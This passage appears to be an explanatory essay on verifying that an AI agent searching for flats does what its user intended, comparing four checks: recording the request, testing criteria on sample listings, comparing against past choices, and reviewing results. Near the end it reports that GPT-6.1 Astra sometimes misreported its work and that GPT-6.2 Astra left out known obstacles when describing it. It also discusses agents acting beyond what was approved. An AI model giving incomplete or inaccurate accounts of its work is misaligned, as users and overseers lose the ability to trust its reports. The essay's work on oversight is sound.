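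The score can have a clear meaning if it predicts something that will happen. The agent could record how likely it thinks she is to want to view each flat, and she could then decide without seeing the predictions. If she wants to view about 70 of every 100 flats that the agent rated at 70%, those ratings are well founded. This checks how well the agent knows her choices, not her intention, but she makes the choices before she knows how any flat will turn out.

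### What each way of checking catches

A tester can take different positions on different parts of the request. Some parts are limits to enforce, some are evidence to weigh, and some are questions she has not yet answered. She has to find out which is which, and four procedures can help, each by revealing a different kind of fault.

| Procedure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Record the request before the agent starts | An agent that goes beyond its instructions, and people who redescribe the request later | Anything she left out or got wrong about herself |
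| Try the request on sample listings | Missing criteria and vague words | Situations that the sample does not include |
| Compare the request with her past choices | False beliefs about what drives her choices | Habits that she wants to break |
| Have her review the result | Problems that nobody foresaw | Errors she does not notice, and flats she never sees |

**Recording the request.** *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a system that compares an agent's final action, such as a bank transfer to a particular account, with a record of what the user intended. The system then issues a single-use permission for that action alone. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same permission arrived at the same time, and exactly one succeeded.

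The one-time permission prevents an agent from getting approval for one action and carrying out another. But Wu and colleagues say their system does not establish that the record correctly represents what the person had in mind, so it would not catch a false belief. Bhatia and Neuman make the same point about Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in 2026. It binds a purchase to an amount, a merchant and a time window, but it only carries the user's open-ended instructions and does not enforce them.

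**Trying the criteria on sample listings.** Before the search begins, the tester could apply the woman's criteria to a dozen listings and ask her whether she agrees with each verdict. If a fourth-floor flat without a lift meets the criteria and she objects, she has found the missing criterion. She may also discover that by "half an hour" she meant half an hour at eight in the morning. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which being able to ask for clarification improved agents' success at tasks by up to 74%.

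The sample needs to include flats that meet some of her criteria but not others. The tester should ask her which flats she would view but not why, because giving reasons can change what people like. Even so, the examples may lead her to form a preference she did not have before, which is acceptable if the tester records it as a decision she has just made.

Comparing the stated intent with her choices is the only one of the four methods that can show the woman is wrong about what drives those choices. If she sincerely believes that the commute matters most, she will say so in her request and judge the sample by it, so only the flats she saved before anyone asked will show something different. The tester cannot determine from the comparison which source to follow, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give, and should therefore show her the conflict and let her settle it. If she does not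 want to, the tester can still work out a range that must contain the agent's true accuracy.

**Reviewing the result.** Asking the woman afterwards whether she got what she wanted seems the most natural check, but it is the easiest to get wrong. Because of choice blindness, she may approve a viewing of the wrong flat and explain why she wanted it. Frequent requests for approval make this worse. Wang and colleagues point out that one coding task can trigger dozens of these requests, and that users who click "always allow" to stop the interruptions permanently expand the agent's permissions.

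Her review also depends on accurate information about what the agent did. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's report that the later GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. The woman should therefore see a record that the agent did not write, showing her original request and the flats she chose next to what the agent booked.

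The tester can also measure how reliable her approval is. With her permission, the tester could plant 15 mistakes in the agent's work over several weeks and count how many she catches. Suppose she catches 3 of the 15 and objects to 2 real mistakes over the same period. If real mistakes are as easy to see as the planted ones, she is catching about one in five, and the agent has probably made about 10 real mistakes. This estimate is rough, since it would have been 6 if she had caught 5 of the 15. The tester should point out each planted mistake soon afterwards, without first asking her to explain it, because people who defend an answer they never gave may start to believe it.
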